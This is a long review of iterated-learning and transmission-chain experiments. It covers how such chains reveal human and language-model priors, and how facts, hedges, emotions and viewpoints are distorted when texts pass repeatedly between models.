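The convergence theorem predicts where a chain will end if the prior is known. Researchers can also use it in reverse to estimate an unknown prior, by running many chains until the seed stops mattering and treating the final versions as samples from that prior. This is useful because people usually can't state their expectations as a probability distribution, and a single answer reveals little about those expectations. In Reali and Griffiths' experiment on object names, a strong expectation of consistency barely affected one person's answers but became obvious after a few links.

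Using chains to measure priors can easily become circular. If researchers learn the prior only from the end of a chain, they can't also use that chain as evidence that chains end at the prior. The most informative studies compare the endpoint with something measured in another way.

### Straight lines and life spans

Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, used chains to study what people know about everyday quantities. Two years earlier, the same researchers had tried the method on a simpler problem, where other experiments had already shown what people expect. Each student learned what height of vertical bar went with each width of horizontal bar, then guessed the heights for a mix of old and new widths. The next student learned from those guesses. The first student in each nine-person chain learned pairs that followed a rising straight line, a falling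 one or a U-shaped curve, or pairs that were random.

People find rising lines easiest to learn. Of the 32 chains, 28 ended with a rising line, including 20 of the 24 that had started with something else. Three chains ended with a falling line and one never settled. The falling lines could mean people consider such relationships possible but less likely, which would fit the theorem. But two of those three chains had started with a falling line, and nine links may have been too few for them to change.

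In the later experiment, each of 35 people gave every answer in their own chains. A typical question was how long a 39-year-old man would live. If someone answered 76, the computer picked a random age up to 76 and later asked about a man of that age. The random choice matches the chance of meeting a man at any particular point in his life. Participants answered 20 questions about each of eight quantities, including film takings, cake baking times and the lengths of Pharaohs' reigns. The questions were mixed together to make the chains harder to follow.

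For six of the quantities, Lewandowsky and colleagues could compare people's last ten answers with real statistics. The answers often had a similar distribution, though people misjudged how widely the Pharaohs' reigns and film takings varied. A Bayesian model that used the real statistics as its prior predicted the answers well, with an average R² of 0.93. Some of this agreement was automatic, because the researchers gave the model the same ages and amounts that participants had seen, which came from the participants' own earlier answers.

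The chains were more useful for ruling out a rival explanation. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei had proposed in 2008 that people remember only about two examples of each quantity and answer with the smallest one still possible. Someone who remembers two men who died at 70 and 89 would say that a 50-year-old will live to 70. The next question would then be about someone aged 70 or younger, so the answer would stay at 70 for the rest of the chain.

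Real participants didn't get stuck like this. Even in the last ten questions, their predicted life span rose by an average of 0.22 years for each extra year of the man's current age, and the average slope was also positive for the other five quantities. The two explanations are hard to tell apart when researchers ask many people one question each, because people with two memories each can together produce a realistic spread of answers.

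### Rhythms and remembered positions

Musical rhythm suits this method because a chain can start from almost any rhythm and the task needs few words. In *Integer Ratio Priors on Musical Rhythm Revealed Cross-culturally by Iterated Reproduction* (2017), Nori Jacoby and Josh McDermott asked people to reproduce random rhythms, then played their reproductions back to them as the next rhythm to copy. Rhythms from both American musicians and non-musicians drifted toward simple whole-number ratios. Those from the Tsimane, an Amazonian society, also ended up at whole-number ratios, but different ones. MIT News reports that the Tsimane ratios seem to match the few existing records of their music.

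Jacoby, Polak and colleagues (2024), in *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*, repeated the experiment with 39 groups in 15 countries. Participants tapped along to a repeating two-second cycle of three clicks, and each rhythm went through five reproductions. One common endpoint was the ratio 1:1:2, with gaps of half a second, half a second and one second. Every group favoured whole-number ratios, but which ones they favoured varied and often reflected local music.

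It's less clear that these endpoints reflect what people expect to hear. Some rhythms might be easier to tap, which would also pull the chain toward them. The researchers have some evidence against this. Musicians tap much more precisely than other people, yet their chains ended in similar places. The 2017 study also found the same prior when people reproduced the rhythms in a different way, and the prior correctly predicted how well people could tell rhythms apart. Jacoby and colleagues still warn that what they call a prior may not be purely perceptual. *Why Do Durations in Musical Rhythms Conform to Small Integer Ratios?* looks for an explanation in general principles of perception that don't involve whole-number ratios.

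Thomas Langlois, Jacoby, Griffiths and others have used similar chains to study how people remember positions in images. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Iterated Learning*, this work led to a model in which biases in the remembered positions reflect an efficient division of limited perceptual resources. If that is right, a chain may drift toward a place in an image because of how people perceive the image, even if they don't particularly expect objects to be there.

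### Giving the same task to a language model

In an early attempt to measure a language model's prior, Yamakoshi and colleagues used the chains in which BERT replaced a sentence's words one at a time. They compared the resulting sentences with BERT's training text. Words common in that text were generally also common in the chains (a rank correlation of 0.75), but some of the sentences the chains produced made no sense, such as one about a girl who grew up with "three sisters and ten sisters".

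Zhu and Griffiths adapted the human experiments for GPT-4. To measure its expectations about men's life spans, they used the following procedure:

1. A program picks a random starting age, with an upper limit of 150.
2. It tells GPT-4 that a man is this age and asks how long he will live.
3. It picks a new age at random between 1 and GPT-4's answer.
4. It asks the question again with the new age, without showing GPT-4 the earlier answers.
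5. After 12 rounds, it records the last answer as one sample from the prior.

They ran 100 chains for each task. GPT-4 itself didn't change during the experiment, because nobody trained it on its answers.

The other tasks needed different random steps. In the coin task, GPT-4 received the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in the next 100. If it predicted 60, the program simulated ten flips of a coin with a 60% chance of heads. In the causal task, GPT-4 received data on how often a gene was active in 16 DNA fragments exposed to a protein and in 16 that were not. It estimated how often the gene would be active without the protein and how strongly the protein affected the gene. The program then simulated new fragments from those estimates.

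Zhu and Griffiths concluded that GPT-4's priors were broadly similar to people's. For everyday quantities, the most common answers matched, but GPT-4's estimates of how long Pharaohs reigned were more realistic. People tend to overestimate these reigns, apparently because they have modern life spans in mind. The causal priors also looked alike, but Zhu and Griffiths had to judge this by eye because the human results were available only as graphs.

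They also tested whether the causal priors could predict GPT-4's answers to new questions, which is a better check than visual similarity. Predictions based on the measured prior correlated only slightly better with GPT-4's answers than those of a model that treated all causal strengths as equally likely. The correlation rose from 0.85 to 0.86 when the protein could activate the gene, and from 0.72 to 0.79 when it could suppress the gene, though in the second case the typical error also rose slightly, from 0.26 to 0.27. A chain may therefore measure a language model's prior correctly even if that prior does little to help predict the model's answers when it has plenty of evidence.

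Zhu and Griffiths also used chains to get forecasts from GPT-4. They told it when human-level AI would arrive and asked when superhuman AI would follow, then chose a random year between 2024 and its answer as the next date for human-level AI. The median final answer was 2042. But a model with no opinion about either date could produce a similar result by always adding nine years to the date it was given. On average, the random step would halve the distance from 2024 and the model would then add nine years, so its answers would eventually average 18 years after 2024, which is also 2042. GPT-4 may not have followed such a rule, but the final answers alone aren't enough to rule it out.

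### When a model doesn't sample

The theorem requires GPT-4 to sample from a posterior, which setting its temperature to 1 doesn't guarantee. That setting only makes GPT-4 sample each piece of text with the probability it has calculated. If it assigns a 99% probability to one number, it will nearly always answer with that number, even if a Bayesian with the same beliefs would be quite uncertain.

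Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, show how this can produce a false prior in the coin task. A model that always repeats the proportion it has just seen will predict 70 heads in 100 flips after seeing seven in ten. The next ten flips might include eight heads, and the model will then predict 80. Eventually, chance will produce ten heads or ten tails. The model will then predict the same result for every flip, and the chain will never change again.

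The average number of heads across many chains stays the same from round to round, so if every chain starts with seven heads in ten, 70% must end with all heads and 30% with all tails. Someone who assumed that the model was sampling would conclude that it has a strong prior for coins that land the same way every time, although it has no prior about coins.

GPT-4's coin chains mostly ended near all heads or all tails. Zhu and Griffiths compared them with Reali and Griffiths' object-name chains, which also went to extremes. But people's coin-flip chains had mostly moved toward an even split, so GPT-4's result differs from that of the most similar human experiment.

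Cui and Yu propose starting chains from different seeds and comparing where they end. If the endpoints depend on the seed, the model probably isn't sampling from a posterior. They tried this with six models from 2024, using seeds from zero to ten heads in the coin task.

| Model | Where the coin chains ended | Did the seed affect the endpoint? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | All heads or all tails | Yes |
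| GPT-4o | Almost always all heads | No |
| Gemma 2 2B | Mostly all tails | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Around half heads | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Around half heads | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly low proportions of heads | No |

GPT-4o mini behaved almost exactly like the imaginary model that repeats what it has seen. The two Claude models gave the answer most people would expect for a coin. These models are now old, so the individual results are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that the same chain can measure a plausible prior in one model and an artefact in another.

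The test can mislead because a small quirk in how a model answers can determine where all of its chains end. GPT-4o's chains ended in the same place from every seed, as they should if it were sampling, but its prior is probably not that coins always land heads. Cui and Yu found that it avoided predicting zero heads. A chain could therefore leave ten tails but not ten heads, and nearly every chain eventually got stuck on heads. Gemma 2 seemed to have the opposite tendency.

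All six models passed the test when Cui and Yu asked about life spans, which they interpret as evidence of sampling. But the test is better at detecting models that aren't sampling than at confirming that the others are. The imaginary forecaster that always adds nine years would also pass, because the random step gradually erases the starting date. Cui and Yu acknowledge that a deterministic process can become independent of its seed, but they think that such independence usually reflects a real prior.

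A more direct check would be to ask a model the same question many times, without a chain, and see whether its answers vary as much as its supposed prior implies. The same problem applies to people. Lewandowsky and colleagues point out that they could observe only the combined result of their participants' priors and the way participants chose their answers, not either one separately.

### Knowing when a chain has converged

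Even if everyone samples, researchers have to decide when the seed no longer affects the answers. Lewandowsky and colleagues looked for the first question at which people with different seeds did not give significantly different answers. For three of the eight quantities, this was the first question, when people were still responding directly to the seed. With 35 people divided among five seeds, the test could easily have missed real differences, so the lack of significant ones is weak evidence that the chains had converged.

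Zhu and Griffiths had a similar problem with GPT-4's coin chains. They estimated that these chains converged after one round, but the answers kept moving toward the extremes afterward. The test they describe for their causal chains mainly detects whether one group of answers tends to be higher than another, so it can miss a change in which half of the chains move up and half move down. Their film-takings chains took an estimated 11 of the 12 rounds to converge, which left almost no later answers to confirm that they had.

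Chains can also become similar to one another before they reach their endpoint. In *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, 266 people listened to sentences over background noise and repeated them aloud for the next person. They repeated 82% of the words correctly at each link, but a sentence about teeth chewing food could still turn into one about a key and the law. After about 25 links, the chains had become much more similar, but their sentences were still becoming more probable as English, so the researchers didn't treat the final sentences as samples from people's expectations. They instead tested how well language models predicted the direction of change. Models that represent the structure of a sentence did better than models that use only the preceding few words.

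Computer chains can run for much longer than human ones, but they can get stuck. Some of Yamakoshi and colleagues' BERT chains repeated one sentence for 5,000 rounds. To prevent this, the researchers gave each chain a 1 in 1,000 chance per round of blanking out the whole sentence and starting again. They also discarded the first 1,000 rounds and kept only one sentence in every 500 after that, because neighbouring sentences were too similar to count as separate evidence. Human experiments collect too few answers to discard so many.

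Bravo-Hermsdorff (2023), in *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks*, points out that the time a chain needs depends partly on the prior, which is what researchers are trying to measure. It also depends on how much each person sees, so an experiment that transmits messages very accurately is a slow way to measure a prior.

Bravo-Hermsdorff's solution is to use every answer, including the early ones, instead of waiting for the chains to converge. More than 1,200 people saw partial maps of friendships or of routes between places and filled in the missing connections. Bravo-Hermsdorff then looked for the prior that best explained their responses. In the friendship maps, for example, people tended to assume that two friends of the same person were also friends with each other. This approach avoids having to guess when a chain has converged, but it still assumes that everyone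 has the same prior and samples from the posterior. If people answer in some other way, the estimate can be wrong even with a large number of answers.

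## What happens to text passed between language models

Zhu and Griffiths gave GPT-4 only a few numbers at each step. When models pass on stories or news reports, they also have to choose what to keep and how to word it. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave an early version of ChatGPT material from five earlier experiments with people. ChatGPT summarised each text, then summarised that summary, and then summarised the result. The researchers ran each chain five times.

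Like people, ChatGPT kept more of the social, negative and threatening information, and more of what fitted gender stereotypes. But it favoured stereotypical details from the first summary, whereas people in the original stereotype experiment at first kept more of the details that contradicted the stereotypes. Unlike people, it also kept gossip better than ordinary social information. Acerbi and Stubbersfield think the similarities come from the training text, which people wrote and which already contains more of what they like to repeat.

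Most of the change happened in the first summary, so a chain was hardly necessary to reveal these preferences. ChatGPT was also told to make the story shorter and that it could omit information, so the experiment shows what it left out when it had to cut something.

### Narrow tasks and open ones

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* tested how much the task matters. The researchers gave six models 20 texts written by people and one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. Every link in a chain followed the same instruction. They ran each combination of model, text and instruction five times, for a total of 1,800 chains of 50 links each.

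Software scored each version on four properties. Toxicity was the estimated probability that a text was rude or disrespectful, and positivity ran from −1 to 1. Difficulty was the estimated years of schooling a reader would need, based on sentence length and the share of difficult words. Length was the number of characters.

To find attractors, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicted a property's value at the end of a chain from its value in the seed:

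final value = a + b × initial value

The attractor's position is a/(1 − b), the value that the line leaves unchanged, and its strength is 1 − b. Suppose that a is 300 characters and b is 0.4. The attractor would be at 500 characters, with a strength of 0.6. A seed of 1,000 characters would end at about 700, and one of 200 at about 380. At a strength of 1, the seed's length would not affect the expected final length.

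Attractors were strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. A further experiment that varied only how much freedom the instructions gave showed the same pattern. This makes sense because a faithful paraphrase has to follow the text's tone and content, while a continuation doesn't have to repeat any of it, so more of each new version comes from the model's own tendencies.

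Toxicity had the strongest attractors and soon fell close to zero. Other changes depended on the model. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to make texts shorter, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral made them longer. The first link did not always predict how models would compare later in the chain. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's first versions were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine links Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's.

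The strength score measures how little the ending depends on the seed, not how closely the endings agree. In the two Llama models' chains, positivity settled into two clusters. A straight-line fit still gives a single attractor, which could fall between the clusters, where there are few texts. None of the four measures concerns accuracy, so a news report could get every fact wrong without its scores changing.

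### Translating back and forth

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, measured accuracy as small models translated short English texts into another language and back 100 times. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, split each English version into separate claims and checked them against the original. This method catches false statements but doesn't penalise omissions.

One news item described a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. In the version after ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus received a $50,000 fine. In the version after 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock that caused an explosion.

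Thai generally caused the fastest loss of accuracy of the six languages tested, while French, German and Dutch caused little. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less Thai in training. Thai is also less like English, which could explain the result too, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

More complicated chains lost accuracy very quickly. When each round went through French and Thai, and the work was split randomly between two models, the accuracy score fell to 6.3% by the tenth round and 4% by the hundredth. Adding Chinese and German lowered the tenth-round score to 5.4%. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that extra languages speed up the distortion. But the chains with Chinese and German had completed 50 translations by the tenth round, compared with 30 for the others, so the extra translations alone could explain the difference.

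Two changes reduced the distortion. The first was a lower temperature, which makes a model's output less random. With the temperature almost at zero, accuracy in English–French chains fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, whereas at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. Near zero, a model gives nearly the same output whenever it receives the same input, so once a round returns the text unchanged, later rounds should do the same.

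The second was a stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or change any details. Each of these tests used only one model and 30 news articles. The low-temperature chains suggest that distortion can stop after a small initial loss, although Mohamed and colleagues call it unavoidable.

### Passing on "the important parts"

Ghafouri and Ferrara used a looser instruction and a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each link in the chain was a fresh copy of the model, run at a temperature of 1, with no memory of earlier links. It received the previous message and an instruction to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. After 100 links, another copy rewrote the message for a human reader. The researchers ran 100 chains for each starting message, using different starting messages to study facts, certainty, viewpoints, arguments and emotions.

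When the seed was the library article, about nine of the 26 details survived. The name of the city survived in every chain and the city council in half of them. Sums of money and other quantities also survived fairly well. Dates survived 35% of the time, and the result of the council vote survived in 30% of chains. Most percentages, quotations, claims and hedges disappeared within a few links. The copy that wrote the final version saw only the last message and restored almost nothing.

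Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chains deleted information rather than replacing it. The article shrank to about 50 words, but the output they showed to readers also contains errors. It dates the start of the project to January 2024, although the original gave no year. It also says the renovation could go 40% over budget, but in the original that figure referred to a parks project in 2019. Checking only whether the figure appears in the output would miss this second error.

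Another chain began with a post from someone changing jobs and moving to Seattle. It ended with a search for housing near a light rail line, which was not in the post.

### Why the losses level off

The library chains lost few details after the first 20 links. If the rate of loss had been constant, the number of surviving details would have kept falling toward zero. There are two possible explanations for why the loss slowed.

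One explanation is that some details are more fragile than others. If nine of the 26 were permanent and each of the others had a 15% chance of being lost at every link, nearly ten details would remain after 20 links and nine after 100. The other explanation is that a given detail is less likely to be lost as the message gets shorter. A model might drop much of a 195-word article as unimportant, but once earlier links have cut it to 50 words, there is much less to remove.

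The second explanation predicts that a detail will survive better when it has less competition. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested something similar with two debates, one about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes and the other about inviting a controversial speaker to a university. They sent four arguments about each debate down the chains together, and also sent each argument on its own. They measured survival by counting how many of eight key words or phrases from each argument remained.

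The environmental argument for apartments kept 34% of its key phrases when it was passed on alone but only 14% when it was passed on with the other three arguments. The argument about the university's reputation kept 38% alone and 15% with the others. Competition therefore seems to hurt some arguments but not others. The safety argument did equally well either way, and the free-speech argument kept more of its key phrases with the others (27%) than alone (18%).

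### Arguments and viewpoints

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested whether persuasive arguments outlast weaker ones. In the combined texts, arguments they classified as strong kept 25% of their key phrases, while weak ones kept 14%. Arguments for and against each proposal survived about equally well, so they describe the chain as a filter for quality rather than ideology.

The word lists cast doubt on this conclusion. One final version of the university debate says that universities use a "four-pillar framework" of free expression, educational value, physical safety and institutional reputation, but gives no reasons for or against any of them. The list for the free-speech argument includes both "free expression" and "expression", and the safety list includes both "physical safety" and "safety". Just naming the four topics therefore scores 25% for each strong argument and 12.5% for each weak one.

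That gap of 12.5 percentage points is almost as large as the 13.3-point gap the researchers found in this debate, so much of the apparent advantage of strong arguments could come from the scoring. Comparing the same argument alone and alongside others is more reliable because the word list stays the same.

The discussion of data privacy similarly lost its separate viewpoints. The original described three views that people hold. After 100 links, an average of 0.91 remained, as measured by a keyword count, and 59% of the texts still acknowledged that the options involve trade-offs. The average rating rose from 1.33 to 3.29 on the five-point scale that runs from a description of people's views to an analytical framework.

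The texts became only slightly more directive about what readers should think, but they often no longer made clear that people disagreed. A manager who read such a summary might learn which factors matter but not that two departments want different things.

### Emotions

Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five posts about the same job change, ranging from flat to ecstatic, and all five became calmer as they passed between language models. On a seven-point scale of emotional intensity, the most intense post fell from 6.75 to 3.65, the second most intense from 5.05 to 1.50, and the middle one from 4.02 to 3.17.

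Five other posts each expressed a different emotion. After 100 links, a language model still identified the original emotion as the main one in 96% of chains for anxiety, 94% for anger and 89% for joy, but only 32% for hope and 4% for disgust.

The same model classified 61% of the posts that had begun with disgust as hopeful, but it had to choose one of the five emotions and couldn't answer "neutral". By the end, the average tone of these posts was almost exactly neutral, so many of them may just have been bland announcements of a new job.

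The rewrite for a human reader often changed the emotion more than the previous 100 links had. The share of anxious posts that still seemed mainly anxious dropped from 96% to 27%, and the share of angry posts that still seemed angry dropped from 94% to 59%. Most of the posts that no longer seemed anxious or angry now seemed hopeful. In the earlier links, Gemini had been writing for another AI agent, so changing the intended audience apparently made its rewrites much more upbeat.

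### What readers made of the results

Ghafouri and Ferrara ran five studies with about 200 readers in each. Some read the original texts and others read versions from the end of a chain. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42% among readers of the later version. Hardly anyone in the second group knew how many jobs the project would create or which councillor objected, because their version left out both details. They also felt less informed, but they supported the project about as much as the first group did.

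In the university debate, ratings of whether the text presented both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46 out of 7. Readers of the later version were just as likely to support the speaker's visit but less confident in their opinion. With the data-privacy text, people felt they understood the issue less well after reading the shorter version.

Readers also found the later versions of the emotional posts less genuine. These versions were reports about "a user" or "the user", so they were unlikely to read like someone's own account of their feelings. The artificial-sweetener texts seemed more credible after the chain, although the originals had been unnaturally cautious or emphatic. Each comparison used only one later version of a text, so another chain's output might have received different ratings.

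### Changing the instruction

In the library chains, Gemini was asked to share the important parts, which implied leaving something out. The results therefore show what Gemini chose to keep, but they are poor evidence about what it would lose if it had to keep everything. The strong models in Zeng's experiment did very well when they had to keep everything.

A hundred chains from one news article show how much Gemini's output varies for that article, but not what would happen with other articles. Ghafouri and Ferrara expect other models to behave similarly. Shortening a message when asked for its important parts may well be common, but the plateau at nine details probably depends on the model and the article.

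*The PIMMUR Principles* tests the instruction more directly. It repeated another team's published simulation of the telephone game, in which 15 agents were told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". It then ran the simulation without that phrase, and again with agents told to be as inaccurate as possible. Similarity to the original message fell faster without the accuracy instruction.

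Agents with no accuracy instruction did not differ significantly from those that tried to be inaccurate (p = 0.079). The two groups may still have differed in accuracy, because the test could have missed a real difference and embedding similarity is a poor measure of accuracy.

*The PIMMUR Principles* treats the accuracy instruction as a flaw because the original simulation was supposed to show how people communicate. But some experiments with people, including Allport and Postman's, used a similar instruction. Knowing the instruction's effect is also useful to someone who wants AI agents to pass on a message, since they can choose what to tell the agents.

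### Forgetting and rewriting

The people in Bartlett's chains, and in Allport and Postman's, had to rely on memory. A language model in these experiments still has the whole previous message available when it writes the next one. If Gemini leaves out the 35 new jobs, it hasn't forgotten them as a person might, and it could probably still give the right number if asked at that point.

Models can also make mistakes without being instructed to. The errors in the Thai translations, for example, are more like mishearing a message than choosing what to repeat.

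People also change messages for reasons other than forgetting. In the story-writing chains that Li and colleagues studied, people and GPT-4 Turbo could both read the previous contributor's work. A language model then classified what each contributor had done. People dropped part of the story in 14% of their actions and transformed part of it in another 8%. GPT-4 Turbo relied much more on paraphrasing (44%) and elaboration (10%). The instructions asked for creativity rather than accuracy, so people may have been trying to improve the story.

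People and models both adjust a message to its audience. Lyons and Kashima's participants used more stereotypical details when they thought their listeners shared the stereotype, and Gemini made anxious posts more hopeful when it wrote for a human reader. In both cases, the message can lose information that the person or model passing it on still has.

Instructions to be accurate may help a model more than a person, because a model can copy any detail that the previous link included. When people imagined giving a statement to a policeman, their retellings were more detailed at first, but this advantage had disappeared by the fourth link.

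## How hedges and qualifiers disappear from claims

A language model can copy every name and number in a sentence and still make its claim stronger. The sentence can lose its uncertainty, as when "the drug may reduce pain" becomes "the drug reduces pain". It can lose its scope, as when "the drug reduced pain in this sample" also becomes "the drug reduces pain". It can lose its attribution, as when "the council member argued that the timeline was unrealistic" becomes "the timeline is unrealistic".

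Hedges and qualifiers are easy to drop because the sentence still reads as complete without them. A reader who sees only "the drug reduces pain" can't tell that the original included "may". An instruction can lose a constraint such as "only if the client agrees" in the same way. People who shorten a text also tend to check that they have covered its main topics, and cutting hedges shortens the text without losing any topics.

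The usual ways of judging summaries do little to discourage dropping hedges. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) traces the view that language models have largely solved summarisation to three findings: people prefer the models' summaries, models acting as judges also prefer them, and these summaries contain fewer invented details than human ones. None of these findings depends on checking whether the hedges were kept. Some newer evaluations include this check, such as the checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026), which covers whether a summary omits words such as "may" and "suggests", and whether it attributes the claims of particular people or studies to a broader consensus.

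### Conclusions that lose their limits

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, mainly studied the loss of scope. They collected 4,900 summaries of research abstracts and full medical articles from ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it met any of three conditions:

- It described a whole category without saying how many members it applied to, as in "parental warmth is protective".
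- It gave the result in the present tense rather than the past.
- It recommended an action instead of describing a result.

One paper reported that certain weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described dulaglutide as an effective and safe treatment for such patients, without mentioning the doses or the 26 weeks.

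Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion. Such conclusions were usually more common in the models' summaries, especially when the prompt told the models not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Generalised conclusions, simple request | With the accuracy instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
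| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy instruction may have backfired, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant does, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that the instruction didn't mention scope, and a model can change "reduced" to "reduces" without making an obvious error.

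The summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts in how often they generalised. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the only model that generalised less often when given the accuracy instruction. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was faithful, because it produced twice as many generalised conclusions as the abstracts and only one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, whose difference from the abstracts just reached significance. The evidence for Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is stronger.

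GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek also summarised 100 full articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a medical digest. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. Peters and Chin-Yee describe the models' summaries as nearly five times more likely than the experts' to contain broad generalisations, but this figure (4.85) is an odds ratio, so the difference in likelihood is smaller. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries had contained one, about 68% of the models' would have, a little over twice as many. The experts were also writing for other experts, so a university press office might have overgeneralised more.

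This strict coding counts a change from "did not" to "does not" as a broader claim, even though many readers would hardly notice the difference. But readers do seem to differ over how much a general statement covers. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people to rate one-sentence research conclusions. Laypeople rated unqualified conclusions as more broadly applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings. A scientist may therefore write "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" with a limited meaning in mind, and the next person or model may interpret it more broadly even when the wording is unchanged.

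### Certainty in newer models

The overgeneralised summaries often kept a "suggests" or a "may", so a claim can become broader without sounding more certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured certainty separately. They had models reword single sentences from research papers and radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the original or the reworded sentence sounded more certain, without knowing which was which. People agreed only weakly with one another on this task, but GPT-5.4 mini's judgements were closer to the consensus than the average person's.

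The larger models differed a good deal in how they changed the certainty of research findings when rewriting them in newspaper style. Gemini 3.5 Flash made 50% of the findings more certain and 20% less certain. The corresponding figures were 32% and 24% for Claude Opus 4.7, and 15% and 31% for GPT-5.4. Belem and colleagues conclude that models have a general bias toward greater certainty, which holds for most of the models they tested. GPT-5.4 mostly increased certainty when it paraphrased radiology reports, but on the newspaper task it reduced certainty more often than it increased it.

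The bias was stronger when five smaller models reworked whole research abstracts. They increased the certainty of a finding 3 to 11 times as often as they reduced it. However, Belem and colleagues had not yet compared the scoring of these longer texts with human judgements.

They also ran chains in which a model paraphrased its own output five times. Most of the change in research findings came at the first step, but in radiology reports it kept building up. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain stayed about the same. The radiology sentences had about three times as many words expressing uncertainty as the research findings, which may have given the model more to remove at each step.

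Belem and colleagues asked the models to assess each research finding, and their answers had almost no relationship to the changes in certainty. This suggests that the models weren't pulling claims toward their own expectations, which would have strengthened the claims they judged likely and weakened the ones they judged unlikely. The models may instead have learned how certain a newspaper or a medical report usually sounds, but that can't explain all of the changes. Human-written news versions of the same findings differed in certainty from the originals only 24% of the time, compared with 44% to 75% for the five smaller models.

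When the instructions said to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original level of certainty, the share of newspaper sentences with altered certainty fell from 64% to 42%. Increases and decreases became about equally common, so an average would hide most of the remaining changes.

Lowering the temperature gave conflicting results. It made generalised conclusions less common in Peters and Chin-Yee's summaries but increased the changes in certainty here.

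### Reports based on many sources

A model writing a research report has to combine sources that may disagree, which gives it more chances to overstate the evidence. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) had one AI agent search a report's cited documents for evidence that supported each main claim and another search for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model then scored the claim from 1 (a fair account of the evidence) to 5. The researchers consider claims scoring at least 3 materially misleading. On one set of research questions, the share of such claims was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

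These rates are probably too high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more. The ranking of the models is more informative than the rates themselves. The Claude models no longer stand out for their caution, although writing a report from a web search is a different task from summarising a single abstract.

Some of the missing qualifications may never have reached the models. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results, which may leave out a study's limitations. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the models the full documents and told them to match each claim to its evidence, the share of misleading claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone helped much less.

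### Why emphatic claims also become weaker

In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, the library article lost half its hedges after one handoff. Their ten texts about artificial sweeteners, however, converged near 4.4 on the ten-point scale of assertiveness rather than all becoming more certain. The two most cautious texts rose by an average of 1.7 points, and the three most emphatic ones fell by 2.3.

The two results are compatible because one comes from tracking particular phrases and the other from rating the tone of a whole text. If links in the chain delete emphatic words as well as hedges, emphatic texts will become weaker and cautious ones stronger.

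Deletion may not explain everything. The final score of 4.4 is much closer to that of the most assertive of the four hedged texts (4.1) than to that of the least assertive of the five confident ones (5.8), so the final versions probably kept or gained some caution. Ghafouri and Ferrara think that the model added hedges to the overconfident texts, but we can't tell from a tone rating whether it did that or removed emphasis. The most emphatic texts also made more extreme factual claims, such as that sweeteners had eliminated the need for sugar, and dropping those claims would also lower the score.

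The library result is also less clear than the half-life suggests, because it is based on two phrases, "likely to increase" and "acknowledged concerns". The second reports the mayor's reaction more than it limits a claim. The three claims the researchers tracked, including the objection that the timeline was unrealistic, disappeared as quickly as these phrases. In many chains, the warning about costs may have vanished instead of turning into a confident prediction. Losing the warning would make the project look safer, whereas changing "likely" to "certain" would make it look riskier.

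Attribution was lost more gradually. People's names had a half-life of at least seven handoffs, compared with at most three for direct quotations. A retelling could therefore still name the people in the dispute but leave out what they had said.

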